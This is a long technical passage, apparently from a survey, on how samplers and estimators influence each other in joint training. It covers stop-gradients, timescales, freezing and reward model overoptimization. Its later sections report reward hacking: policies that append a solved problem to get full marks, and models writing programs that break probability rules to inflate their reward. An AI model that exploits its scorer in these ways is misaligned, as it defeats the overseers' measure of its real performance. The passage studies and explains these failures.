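GFlowNet training already has this one-way form. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio and colleagues give a loss that compares an object s with a larger object s′, which the sampler makes by adding one piece to s:

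loss = (log [R(s′) × P(remove the piece) × P(stop at s)] / [R(s) × P(add the piece) × P(stop at s′)])².

R is the reward, and the sampler learns the probabilities. When the lamp is lit, the sampler starts from "away" and either stops there or changes the answer to "at home" with probability q. There is only one way back from "at home", and the sampler always stops there, so the probabilities of stepping back and of stopping are both 1. The loss is then (ln [0.45(1 − q) / 0.15q])². It is (ln 3)² at q = 0.5, the same value as before, and zero at q = 0.75.

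The designer usually supplies the reward R, so the sampler's loss cannot change it. In joint training, R comes from a second network that is still learning. In *Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling* (2022), that network is an energy function with its own separate update, and each gradient step on the GFlowNet's loss changes only the GFlowNet's parameters. This has the same effect as a stop-gradient. If the balance loss also trained the energy function, training could reduce the loss by making the rewards more equal, so that they better matched a sampler that had learned nothing.

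### What the experiments found

The closest measurements come from simulation-based science, where researchers can compare results with trusted posteriors. Four studies differ in what they let a consistency loss change. In *JANA*, Radev, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) trained a posterior network and a likelihood network in a single run without a consistency loss. In *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025) added a consistency loss and stopped its gradients from reaching the likelihood network. Earlier sections described the other two studies.

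| Study | Likelihood | What the consistency loss trains |
|---|---|---|
| Radev and colleagues | Learned | Nothing (there is no such loss) |
| Schmitt and colleagues, two-moons test | Learned | Both networks |
| Mishra and colleagues, main experiments | Known formula | Posterior network |
| Kucharský and colleagues, learned-likelihood case | Learned | Posterior network |

*JANA* uses the standard joint loss for complete pairs, which has a separate term for each network. A stop-gradient would therefore change nothing when the likelihood network models the raw data, as it did in the experiments. Radev and colleagues caution that their objective guarantees correct results only in the "small world" of the simulator, since real data may look different.

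Schmitt and colleagues let the gradient run both ways, and it helped in their two-moons test, where the posterior is made of two crescents. With the consistency loss, 512 simulations gave a posterior about as accurate as 4,096 simulations did without it. With 4,096 simulations, the loss also improved the likelihood network, raising the average log-density it gave to test data under the true parameters from 2.91 to 3.90. With 512 simulations, the loss made no difference to the likelihood network. In a separate test on a model of gene expression, they deliberately made the likelihood network too simple, and the posterior did not get substantially worse.

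This does not contradict the lamp example, because their simulated pairs include h. On evenings when the onlooker knows whether the neighbour is in, flattening a correct estimator to 0.6/0.6 lowers its average log-likelihood by about 0.2 per evening, so the likelihood loss penalizes the change. On evenings with only a lamp reading, the same change leaves the average log-likelihood unchanged. Letting gradients run both ways therefore looks reasonable when there are enough complete pairs, but much riskier when the sampler has to fill in h.

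One-way training can work well when its target is right, as it is when the likelihood is known. Mishra and colleagues modelled air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States, using 1,024 simulations and the real records. They measured the error in the posterior mean against a slow but reliable method. For the parameter that links one year's change in traffic to the next, the average error fell from 0.153 to 0.001 when the consistency loss used the records of all 15 countries.

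Kucharský and colleagues found that much of this benefit disappears when the likelihood is learned. They stopped the gradient because the consistency loss no longer has a unique correct solution when both networks are approximations. In one test, they used data from 17 people who decided whether strings of letters were words, and estimated the probability of each person's data under two models of decision-making. Adding all 17 people's data to the consistency loss made the estimates almost identical to those of a slow reference method when the likelihood was known, but brought no apparent improvement when it was learned. In a simpler test with Gaussian data and a learned likelihood, the consistency loss did improve estimates of how strongly the data favoured one model over another, mainly when the data resembled the training data.

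Their explanation is that the likelihood network has to be accurate near the true posterior, and nobody knows in advance where that is. Training it on a wider range of parameters sometimes helped. They also suggest running the simulator again at parameters drawn from the current posterior network, then retraining the likelihood network on the results, much as sequential neural likelihood does.

These results do not show how much the stop-gradient contributed, because the two-moons test used data from the same simulator as the training set, while Kucharský and colleagues deliberately tested on data that their models did not fit. The results do support the conclusion that a stop-gradient cannot make up for an inaccurate estimator.

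### Learning from revised samples

Cooperative training passes the signal in one direction, as a training example. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) pairs an energy-based image model with a sampler that proposes observations (images) rather than hypotheses about them. Given a noisy image, the sampler proposes a slightly cleaner one. The energy-based model then revises the proposal in a few small steps, each of which moves it towards a higher score and adds some random noise. The sampler trains on the revised image as if it were observed data, reducing the squared distance between its own prediction and the revision. This loss does not update the energy-based model.

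The revisions add up over training. Suppose each one covers a fifth of the remaining distance to a good image, and the sampler learns to produce the revised image directly. The next revision starts from there, so after ten rounds the sampler has covered 89% of the original distance. An earlier version of the method had no sampler and needed about 30 revision steps at each noise level. Using fewer steps without a sampler made training diverge or perform worse, but with the sampler a few steps were enough. Zhu and colleagues report better images than earlier energy-based methods produced on two standard datasets, though this does not test the likelihood.

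The sampler still influences the energy-based model, because the revised images serve as the model's negative samples. If a few revision steps leave the image close to the sampler's original proposal, the sampler largely determines where the score goes down. In the first round of the example above, the revised image has moved only a fifth of the way from the proposal to where the model's own samples would be.

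### A famous ablation

The best-known evidence that a stop-gradient can prevent collapse comes from image recognition. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, trained a network called SimSiam without labels. An encoder turns two altered versions of the same photograph into two lists of numbers, and a small second network, the predictor, predicts one list from the other. The loss falls as the prediction gets closer to the actual list, so an encoder that gives every photograph the same output can achieve the lowest possible loss. Similarly, a flat likelihood and a posterior equal to the prior are consistent with each other but carry no information about the data.

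SimSiam puts a stop-gradient on the vector that the predictor has to match. When Chen and He removed it and changed nothing else, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, the network gave every image the same output, and ImageNet accuracy dropped from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance level.

Later work showed that the position of the stop-gradient matters as much as its presence. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) reports 66.62% accuracy for the standard design in its own tests. When the predictor was on the blocked side instead, or on both sides, the outputs collapsed and accuracy was 1%.

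SimSiam needs the predictor because it uses the same encoder for both versions of the photograph and applies the loss in both directions. Without a predictor, the loss is the sum of two −a·b terms, one with b held constant and one with a held constant. The first trains the encoder through a and the second through b, so together they give exactly the gradient of −a·b with no stop-gradient. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* attributes this argument to Chen and He and adds that a random, untrained predictor does not work either. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) bases its own account on a predictor whose high learning rate lets it adapt quickly to the encoder.

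The cancellation applies to samplers and estimators too. If a developer trains the sampler on the consistency loss with gradients to the estimator stopped, then trains the estimator on the same loss with gradients to the sampler stopped, the combined effect of small steps is almost the same as ordinary joint training. The protection works only if the consistency loss never trains the estimator.

### What gets around a stop-gradient

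The sampler's hypotheses still reach the estimator as training data, so the variational update can cause drift even with a stop-gradient. Suppose a correct estimator refits to the coin-tossing sampler's labels when the sampler has moved only halfway to the right answers, to 0.625 for a lit lamp and 0.3125 for a dark one. The estimator's likelihoods move to 0.75 and 0.45, which match the sampler, so training stops there. The difference between the two likelihoods has halved, although no gradient passed between the networks. A stop-gradient likewise doesn't block the influence of the negative samples that the GFlowNet supplies in *Consistent Training via Energy-Based GFlowNets for Modeling Discrete Joint Distributions* (2022).

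Sharing parameters lets the sampler's training affect the energy function more directly. Bengio and colleagues point out that a GFlowNet's final flow, an unnormalized probability for each finished object, contains the same information as the energy. One network can therefore provide both the energy function and the sampler, which they call "appealing". This saves computation, but a stop-gradient on the energy no longer shields it from the sampler's training, because any update to the sampler also changes the energy function's parameters.

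Suppose we change the lamp example so that the two networks share one number, which is added to the sampler's log-odds for "at home" and to the estimator's log-odds for a lit lamp when she is away. The sampler also has its own parameter, and both this parameter and the shared number start at zero. Even when gradients through the estimator's output are stopped, the loss still changes the shared number through the sampler. Training ends with the sampler at 0.70 and the estimator at about 0.9/0.39, which is nearly as bad as the result with no stop-gradient.

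Sharing can also be less obvious. *JANA* optionally has the likelihood network predict a learned summary of the data instead of the data themselves. The posterior network's loss helps train that summary, so it would also affect what the likelihood network has to predict. Radev and colleagues used the raw data in their experiments, which avoids this problem.

Networks can also affect each other through values that the training software stores. Batch normalization rescales a layer's inputs using the average and spread of the current batch, and keeps running averages of both for later use. If the sampler and the estimator share such a layer, each sampler batch that passes through it changes the estimator's later outputs, even when every gradient is zero.

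A shared optimizer, the software that turns gradients into parameter changes, can have similar effects. Many optimizers shrink the combined gradient when its length exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1, a sampler gradient of length 10 and an estimator gradient of length 1 both shrink about tenfold, so a bad sampler slows the estimator's learning. Optimizers with momentum also keep moving a parameter after its gradient has vanished. With a typical setting of 0.9, the remaining movement adds up to nine times the last step, so a stop-gradient introduced halfway through training does not take full effect immediately. Separate layers and separate optimizers remove these problems and add little overhead.

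Finally, a stop-gradient on the estimator's output does not stop the sampler from learning to exploit the estimator's errors. With a score-function estimator, a standard method for training on discrete choices, the sampler needs only the number that the estimator gives to each hypothesis. If r(h) is this number, then

gradient of the average of r(h) = average of r(h) × gradient of log q(h|x),

where both averages are over the sampler's draws. The estimator's derivatives do not appear. For a lit lamp and a coin-tossing sampler, let r be 0.9 for "at home" and 0.3 for "away". The gradient for the sampler's log-odds is 0.15 with or without a stop-gradient around r.

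When hypotheses are continuous, such as the position of an object, the sampler can also use the slope of the estimator's output with respect to the hypothesis h. A stop-gradient around either the estimator's whole output or its parameters alone prevents the sampler's loss from updating those parameters, but only the first removes the slope. Even without the slope, a sampler that tries enough hypotheses can find those that the estimator wrongly scores highly and propose them more often.

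## Does updating the components at different speeds prevent drift?

While the sampler is still learning, it labels the observations with hypotheses that suit an older version of the estimator, and training on these stale labels moves the estimator back towards that version. A two-timescale update is meant to prevent this by making the sampler learn much faster than the estimator. If the sampler catches up before the estimator trains on its labels, the labels match the estimator's current posterior, and the KL term in the variational update no longer moves the estimator.

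### How far behind the sampler falls

Suppose each training step moves the estimator's posterior by v, always in the same direction, and the sampler then closes a fraction c of the gap between its own output and that posterior. A gap of g shrinks to (1 − c)g when the sampler updates, then grows to (1 − c)g + v when the estimator moves again. It stops changing when g = (1 − c)g + v, so the steady lag is

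g = v/c.

If the estimator's probability for "at home" rises by 0.001 per step and the sampler closes 5% of the gap between them per step, the sampler trails by 0.02. Slowing the estimator tenfold cuts the lag to 0.002. The slower estimator needs ten times as many steps to cover the same distance, so it trains on stale labels for longer. But each step does a tenth as much damage for a given lag, so the total damage falls about tenfold.

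In the lamp example, suppose a correct estimator, with likelihoods 0.9 and 0.3, starts with a sampler that picks labels by coin toss. At each step, the sampler closes a fraction c of the gap to the estimator's posterior, while the estimator closes a fraction e of the gap to the likelihoods it would get by refitting to the sampler's labels. The two networks converge somewhere in between, where the difference between the estimator's likelihoods has shrunk from 0.6 to exactly 0.6 × c/(c + e). The right-hand column shows the opposite case, where a meaningless estimator starts with a correct sampler.

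| Sampler's speed relative to the estimator's (c/e) | Estimator that starts at 0.9 / 0.3 | Estimator that starts at 0.6 / 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.627 / 0.573 | 0.873 / 0.327 |
| 1 | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.75 / 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.873 / 0.327 | 0.627 / 0.573 |
| 100 | 0.897 / 0.303 | 0.603 / 0.597 |

A fast sampler protects a correct estimator almost completely, but it protects a wrong one just as well.

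### Which component should be fast

The sampler should update quickly because the estimator and the prior define its target. For any fixed estimator, there is a correct posterior that the sampler could reach before the estimator's next update. The estimator's target is supposed to come from real-world data, so there is no reason to make it track the sampler.

Actor-critic methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, use the opposite arrangement. An actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates how well the actor's current policy will perform. Borkar and Konda (1997), in *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation*, analysed this pair as a two-timescale process. *Actor critic algorithms for hierarchical Markov decision processes* (2019) describes a version in which the critic's value function updates faster than the actor's policy. This makes sense because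 every change to the policy moves the critic's target.

In both settings, the fast component is the one whose target depends on the other component. Applying the rule "make the scorer fast" from reinforcement learning here would produce the setup in the top row of the table, where a correct estimator loses over 90% of the difference between its likelihoods.

### The classical theorem

The standard convergence result comes from Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*. It covers two sets of parameters that repeatedly take noisy steps, with each step's direction depending on both sets. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, restate its assumptions:

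- The step sizes of each component add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. The slow component's step size divided by the fast one's goes to zero.
- The update directions change at a bounded rate as the parameters change, the accumulated effect of the noise stays finite, and the parameters stay bounded.
- For every fixed setting of the slow component, the fast one has a single stable equilibrium that it approaches from any starting point. This equilibrium changes at a bounded rate as the slow component moves.
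- With the fast component held at that equilibrium, the slow one also has a single stable equilibrium that it approaches from any starting point.

Under these assumptions, both components converge with probability one to the slow component's equilibrium and the fast component's matching response.

The step sizes must add up to infinity so that the parameters can move as far as they need to, and their squares must have a finite sum so that the noise eventually dies out. For example, the sampler's step size at update n could be n^(−0.6) and the estimator's 1/n. After a million updates, the sampler's steps are about 250 times as large as the estimator's, and the ratio keeps growing. The estimator therefore stays almost fixed while the sampler adjusts to it. Freezing the estimator completely is the limiting case.

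The lamp satisfies the condition on the fast component, because each estimator between 0 and 1 implies exactly one posterior. But it fails the condition on the slow component. Once the sampler is up to date, the estimator can rest at any point on the line a + b = 1.2, so it has no single equilibrium to approach.

Heusel and colleagues use a later, weaker version of the theorem that allows several equilibria, provided that each one attracts the parameters from some region around it. This version doesn't apply to the lamp either, because 0.9/0.3 doesn't attract even nearby points on the line. At most, we can hope for convergence to the line, and the theorem gives no reason to expect convergence to the true point on it.

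The condition on the fast component is also doubtful for a large sampler network. With the estimator held fixed, the network might settle on proposing only one of two equally good hypotheses, and which one may depend on its initial parameters.

### Constant step sizes and adaptive optimizers

Developers often keep step sizes constant for long stretches of training, which violates the first assumption. The sampler still lags less if it takes larger steps, but neither network is guaranteed to converge to a point.

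Kwon, Dotson and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation*, studied constant step sizes when the update directions are linear in the parameters. They proved that the parameters converge to a stationary distribution, so they keep fluctuating but in a stable pattern. The variance of each component depends mainly on its own step size, while the bias of the pair grows in proportion to both step sizes. Averaging the parameters over many late steps reduces the variance but not the bias.

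Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, extend the analysis of the bias to nonlinear updates. With a fast step size η and a slow step size ε, they find terms proportional to η, ε and ε²/η. The last term is usually minor, since ε²/η is only 0.0001 when η is 0.01 and ε is 0.001. It matters when a developer tries to remove the bias by extrapolation, which means training at several step sizes and combining the results so that the errors cancel. The right weights for combining the results depend on how the two step sizes shrink together. If ε = η^1.5, for example, the three terms shrink as η, η^1.5 and η², and weights designed for whole-number powers would not cancel the η^1.5 term.

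The proof assumes a source of randomness that the parameters don't influence. In joint training, much of the randomness comes from the sampler's own draws, which depend on its parameters, so the result doesn't directly apply.

The estimator also has no single point to fluctuate around, because every point on the line fits equally well. Suppose the random draws of h shift the difference between the lamp's two likelihoods by about 0.001 per step, up or down with equal probability. After 10,000 steps, the difference will typically have moved by about 0.1, even if the sampler matches the estimator's posterior exactly at every step. This wandering would eventually stop if the step size shrank over time.

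Many developers also use Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Heusel and colleagues extend their convergence argument to Adam, but only if the average squared gradients stay constant over time. That assumption is hard to defend while two networks are still changing each other's targets. Adam also changes the tracking model. Its steps stay roughly the same size whether the gap is large or small, so the sampler moves at a roughly fixed speed instead of closing a fixed fraction of the gap. If the estimator moves faster than that, the lag keeps growing instead of settling at v/c.

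### The evidence from adversarial networks

Heusel and colleagues popularized two-timescale updates for generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator is meant to be the fast component because it has to recognize the generator's current images.

The proof guarantees convergence to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can reduce its own loss by a small change to its own parameters. It requires gradients that change at a bounded rate, which rules out networks built from the widely used ReLU. When both components learn at the same speed, the available theory shows only that training keeps returning to a potentially very large neighbourhood of the solution.

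They tested the idea on two types of adversarial network, DCGAN and WGAN-GP. The scores below are Fréchet Inception Distances, which compare statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better.

| Network and images | Same learning rate | Separate learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, celebrity faces | 21.4 | 12.5 |
| DCGAN, bedrooms | 70.4 | 57.5 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 37.7 | 36.9 |
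| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | 20.5 | 9.5 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 29.3 | 24.8 |

Separate learning rates did better in every comparison, but the experiments are weak tests of the theorem. In the DCGAN runs, the generator, which is supposed to be the slow component, had a learning rate 5 to 50 times that of the discriminator. Heusel and colleagues reply that a learning rate does not directly measure how much one network disturbs the other. This is a fair point, but it means that the theory gives little help in choosing the rates. In the WGAN-GP runs on images, the baseline already gave the discriminator five updates for each generator update, so the experiment compared two ways of making the discriminator fast.

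An equilibrium can also be bad. Heusel and colleagues describe one in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image and the discriminator's output is flat around them. The generator then has no gradient to improve with, and the discriminator already has the lowest error it can achieve against this generator.

### Letting the sampler catch up

*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct evidence on lag. A variational autoencoder has an inference network (a sampler) and a generator network (an estimator). These models often suffer posterior collapse, where both networks end up ignoring the hidden variable, as at 0.6/0.6.

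He and colleagues trained such a model on artificial sequences and tracked 500 of them. For each sequence, they compared the average hidden value under the estimator's true posterior with the average under the sampler's output. Both averages began near zero for every sequence. The estimator's averages then began to spread out as it learned to use the hidden variable, but the sampler's hardly moved. Later, the estimator's averages returned to zero. The observations had moved the estimator in a useful direction, but the sampler lagged behind and caused it to drift back.

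Their remedy is to train the sampler until its objective stops improving, usually for 30 to 100 updates, before each update to the estimator. They do this only early in training. After each pass through the data, they measure how much information the sampler's hidden values carry about held-out observations. Once this amount stops rising, usually within five passes, they return to ordinary joint training.

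They tested this on text from Yahoo and Yelp and on images of handwritten characters. In the table, the first number in each pair is the negative log-likelihood of the test data (lower is better). The second is the KL divergence between the sampler's output and the prior, which is zero when the output doesn't depend on the observation.

| Data | Ordinary training | Sampler catches up first | Comparable model with no hidden variable |
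|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 329.0 / 0.0 | 328.2 / 5.6 | 328.0 |
| Yelp | 358.3 / 0.0 | 356.9 / 3.4 | 358.1 |
| Handwritten characters | 89.41 / 1.51 | 89.05 / 2.51 | 89.73 |

The extra sampler updates prevented collapse on both text datasets, but the likelihood improved by less than half a percent. On Yahoo, the model was still no better than one without a hidden variable. A developer who looked only at the likelihood could hardly tell whether the model was using the hidden variable.

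A few extra sampler updates were not enough. In single runs on Yelp, ten per estimator update gave a KL of only 1.1, compared with 3.6 for thirty and 4.2 for fifty. The full procedure took 2.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary training. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) criticizes this added training time and proposes a change to the inference network that adds almost none.

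Collapse can also occur without lag. Wang, Blei and Cunningham proved that it can happen even when inference is exact, and in that case training the sampler more cannot help.

### Waiting for the sampler's loss to fall

GFlowNet-EM uses its threshold on the sampler's average loss, rather than a fixed ratio of updates, to decide when to update the grammar. In the main grammar experiments, Hu and colleagues lowered this threshold steadily from 6 to 3 over 10,000 steps, because the posterior usually gets easier to learn as training goes on.

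Without a threshold, the grammar tended to collapse, with most of its symbols almost never appearing in the parse trees. The threshold's exact value had little effect on the final negative log-likelihood per word, which was between 5.76 and 5.79 for schedules ranging from 12 → 6 down to 4 → 2. Higher thresholds allowed more frequent grammar updates and reached this level sooner.

The threshold made the grammar slower than the sampler by limiting how often the grammar changed, even though the grammar had the higher learning rate (0.001, compared with 0.0001 for the sampler's policy). In the small clustering experiment, Hu and colleagues instead gave the sampler 1,000 updates for every update to the cluster positions, and adding a threshold then had a negligible effect.

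For a simple grammar, the learned sampler was compared with one that draws trees from the exact posterior and therefore has no lag. Training with the exact sampler gave a negative log-likelihood of 5.74, and training with the learned one gave 5.70, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. At least in this case, lag did not measurably worsen the likelihood once grammar updates were delayed to let the sampler catch up.

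However, waiting for the sampler helps only if it can learn to approximate the posterior well. Hu and colleagues also trained samplers for a grammar that never changed. They measured an upper bound on the grammar's negative log-likelihood, which gets closer to the exact value of 5.65 as the sampler improves. Their best sampler achieved 5.97. Without a sleep phase, which trains the sampler on sentences generated by the grammar, the bound was 8.56, so a sampler can be far from the posterior even when the grammar is fixed.

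The loss can also be low despite this failure. It compares probabilities for the trees on which the sampler trains, so the average loss need not rise if the sampler never tries a whole class of good trees. The sleep phase and deliberate exploration reduce this risk by training the sampler on trees it would rarely propose.

### An up-to-date sampler at the wrong answer

To see what remains when lag is gone, suppose the onlooker computes the exact posterior before every refit of the estimator.

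| Estimator at the start | Estimator after many refits | Predicted share of lit evenings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.88 / 0.32 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.32 / 0.88 | 0.6 |

Every run fits the logbook perfectly and ends with a sampler that matches its estimator. None of them reaches 0.9/0.3, because the starting point determines the difference between the two likelihoods. Updating the estimator more slowly would lead to a point on the same line.

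The grammar experiments show a similar gap between fitting the data and recovering a particular structure. Hu and colleagues scored the learned parse trees out of 100 by how well their phrases matched those in trees labelled by people. GFlowNet-EM scored about 35. When they added a preference for the tree shapes that people draw, and gradually removed it over 10,000 steps, the score rose to 48, but the negative log-likelihood got slightly worse, from 5.70 to 5.79. Human labels are only one standard for a good parse, and many of the new trees branched to the right, as English sentences often do. Still, the added preference changed which grammar the training found, in a direction that the likelihood alone would not have favoured.

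## What happens when one component is frozen while the other trains?

Freezing the estimator, unlike slowing its updates, keeps its parameters fixed while the sampler trains, so nothing the sampler does can change the estimator until the freeze ends. A stop-gradient blocks one loss from updating the estimator within one training step, whereas a freeze blocks every loss for a whole phase. However, the sampler then trains against the same estimator errors throughout the phase and learns to produce samples that the estimator scores wrongly.

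### Three schedules

| Schedule | What stays constant | When influence resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the estimator for good | The estimator, and so the sampler's target | Only if somebody retrains or replaces the estimator |
| Alternate frozen phases | The estimator in one phase, the sampler in the next | At every switch |
| Refresh a frozen copy | The copy that scores the sampler's hypotheses | The estimator affects the sampler at each refresh; the sampler can affect the live estimator at any time |

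Alternating phases work only if each phase is long enough. Suppose a sampler starts with 50/50 guesses and has moved 90% of the way to the correct probabilities when training switches to the estimator. Refitting then moves a correct estimator's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.87 and 0.33. The two networks now agree, so later phases don't correct the error.

With a refreshed copy, the developer uses two versions of the estimator. The live version keeps learning, while the sampler trains against a frozen copy that the developer replaces at intervals. This gives the sampler a steady target but does not protect the estimator, because the live version can still learn from the sampler's labels.

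### How a sampler selects for error

Suppose an observation has very many possible hypotheses, all with the same prior and true likelihood. The frozen estimator adds a random error e to each log-likelihood, drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, where e and s are in nats (the units of natural logarithms). A sampler using the true likelihoods would choose evenly among the hypotheses, so the estimator's average error on the chosen hypotheses would be zero.

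The actual sampler draws in proportion to the exponentiated score, so it picks a hypothesis with error e exp(e) times as often as one with no error. Multiplying the Gaussian by this factor gives

exp(−e²/2s²) × exp(e) = exp(s²/2) × exp(−(e − s²)²/2s²).

The right-hand side is a Gaussian with the same spread, centred on s² instead of zero. With s = 2, the estimator therefore overestimates the log-likelihood of the sampler's hypotheses by 4 nats on average, a factor of about 55 in likelihood. It overestimates the likelihood of about 98% of the sampler's draws, compared with half of all hypotheses, even though the sampler matches its target exactly.

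A developer might instead draw 100 hypotheses at random and keep the one with the highest score. On average, the largest of 100 Gaussian errors is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

| Standard deviation of the error (nats) | Average overestimate, sampling in proportion to score | Average overestimate, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 |

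Proportional sampling is safer than the other method when the estimator is accurate, but more dangerous when it is poor. The two methods are equally risky at s = 2.5.

The result assumes that the errors are Gaussian and independent, and that there are enough hypotheses. At s = 5, the formula gives 25 nats, but an error that large occurs in only about one hypothesis in 3.5 million, so a small pool would limit the overestimate. An error that all the hypotheses share has no effect, because it cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the sum. Errors with heavier tails than a Gaussian can make the overestimate much larger.

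Limiting how far the sampler moves also limits the average overestimate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that when rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a policy at KL divergence K from one that ignores the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K) on average. The same argument applies to errors with standard deviation s, so the average overestimate is at most s√(2K). The proportional sampler with s = 2 has K = 2, and its average overestimate equals the maximum of 4.

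### Optimizing against a frozen reward model

Most of the evidence comes from reward models, networks trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. Developers then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of what happens when the policy's training goes too far.

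Because human labels are expensive, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the paper trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. It then froze each proxy and optimized against it, either by reinforcement learning or by keeping the highest-scoring of n responses. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

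With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, they fitted the gold score with two curves:

best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best of n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve from results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline.

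Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. Random noise alone cannot explain the fall. They also analyse a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise. If the reward and the noise have equal variance, the true reward still rises with the proxy score, but only half as much.

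A policy can find such flaws quickly. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that in experiments on math problems, policies reached the maximum reward from some learned scorers within 50 to 100 training steps when the answer format was unconstrained. A policy would fail the assigned problem, then append a different, already solved problem, and the scorer would give full marks.

Testing the scorer before the freeze may not reveal the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before scoring. They consistently beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once a policy trained against them.

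Training a frozen scorer on more data improves the best achievable gold score, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that this score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxies, they could not distinguish this from growth with the logarithm itself. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a frozen scorer can usefully support grows only with the logarithm, which roughly doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

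### How far the comparison holds

A reward model and a likelihood estimator can play the same mathematical role. Reinforcement learning often subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original policy. If the reward is log p(x|h), the original policy is the prior and the penalty is the KL divergence with weight 1, the objective is

average of log p(x|h) − KL(q(h|x) || prior).

The posterior maximizes this objective, so a sampler trained on prior times likelihood has the same target distribution as a policy trained with this reward and penalty.

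However, training stops pushing the sampler further once it reaches the estimator's posterior. Gao and colleagues mostly used no KL penalty, so their policies could keep moving towards whatever scored highest. In the Gaussian example, the sampler's overestimate stops growing at s², although this can already be large.

For each hypothesis, likelihoods also have to sum to one over all possible observations, whereas adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. For discrete observations, no likelihood can exceed 1, so an estimator can overstate the 0.1 probability of a dark lamp when the neighbour is at home by at most a factor of ten. This limit helps little with a long sentence, whose true probability may be extremely small. Likelihoods also don't have to sum to one across hypotheses, so a sampler that searches a million hypotheses for one sentence can still find some for which the estimator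 overstates the sentence's likelihood.

The constraint works only if the sampler cannot evade it. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write probabilistic programs and rewarded them for the likelihood their programs assigned to data. Within the first few steps of both training runs, the models raised their reward by writing programs whose probabilities did not sum to one. Restricting the programming language blocked every type of exploit the researchers had found.

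The most important difference is that developers can correct a reward model by asking people to judge new responses, but they usually cannot look up the true hypothesis behind an observation to correct a likelihood estimator. Evidence that fresh labels repair a reward model may therefore not apply to an estimator whose labels come from the sampler.

### Refreshing the scorer

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict the benefit of refreshing the reward model. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, with a new reward model each time, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with one round. Two rounds add 0.69βd, but doubling that gain takes four rounds in total. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. Refreshing does not reduce the losses from random noise, which affect α.

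*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeatedly refreshing the reward model. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a gold reward model labelled them, and a new proxy reward model trained on the labels. The policy then trained against the frozen proxy for 6,000 steps. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

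Training each new proxy on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover from early overoptimization, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. A new proxy is therefore not enough if the policy has already moved too far. This suggests restarting a sampler from an earlier checkpoint after a bad phase, though none of these studies tested that on a likelihood estimator.

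A more recent method refits its scorer during training. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a small classifier to distinguish a policy's responses from expert demonstrations, and rewarded the policy for responses that looked like the demonstrations. They warn that a classifier fitted only against the initial policy can keep rewarding features that no longer distinguish the policy's responses from the demonstrations. A policy trained directly on the demonstrations beat the original model in 79.0% of untied comparisons. Further training raised this to 85.8% with the refitted classifier, but lowered it to 73.8% with a fixed scorer that averaged helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. The two scorers also rewarded different things, so refitting may not explain the whole difference. The demonstrations stayed the same throughout, so every refit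 included examples that the policy had not produced.
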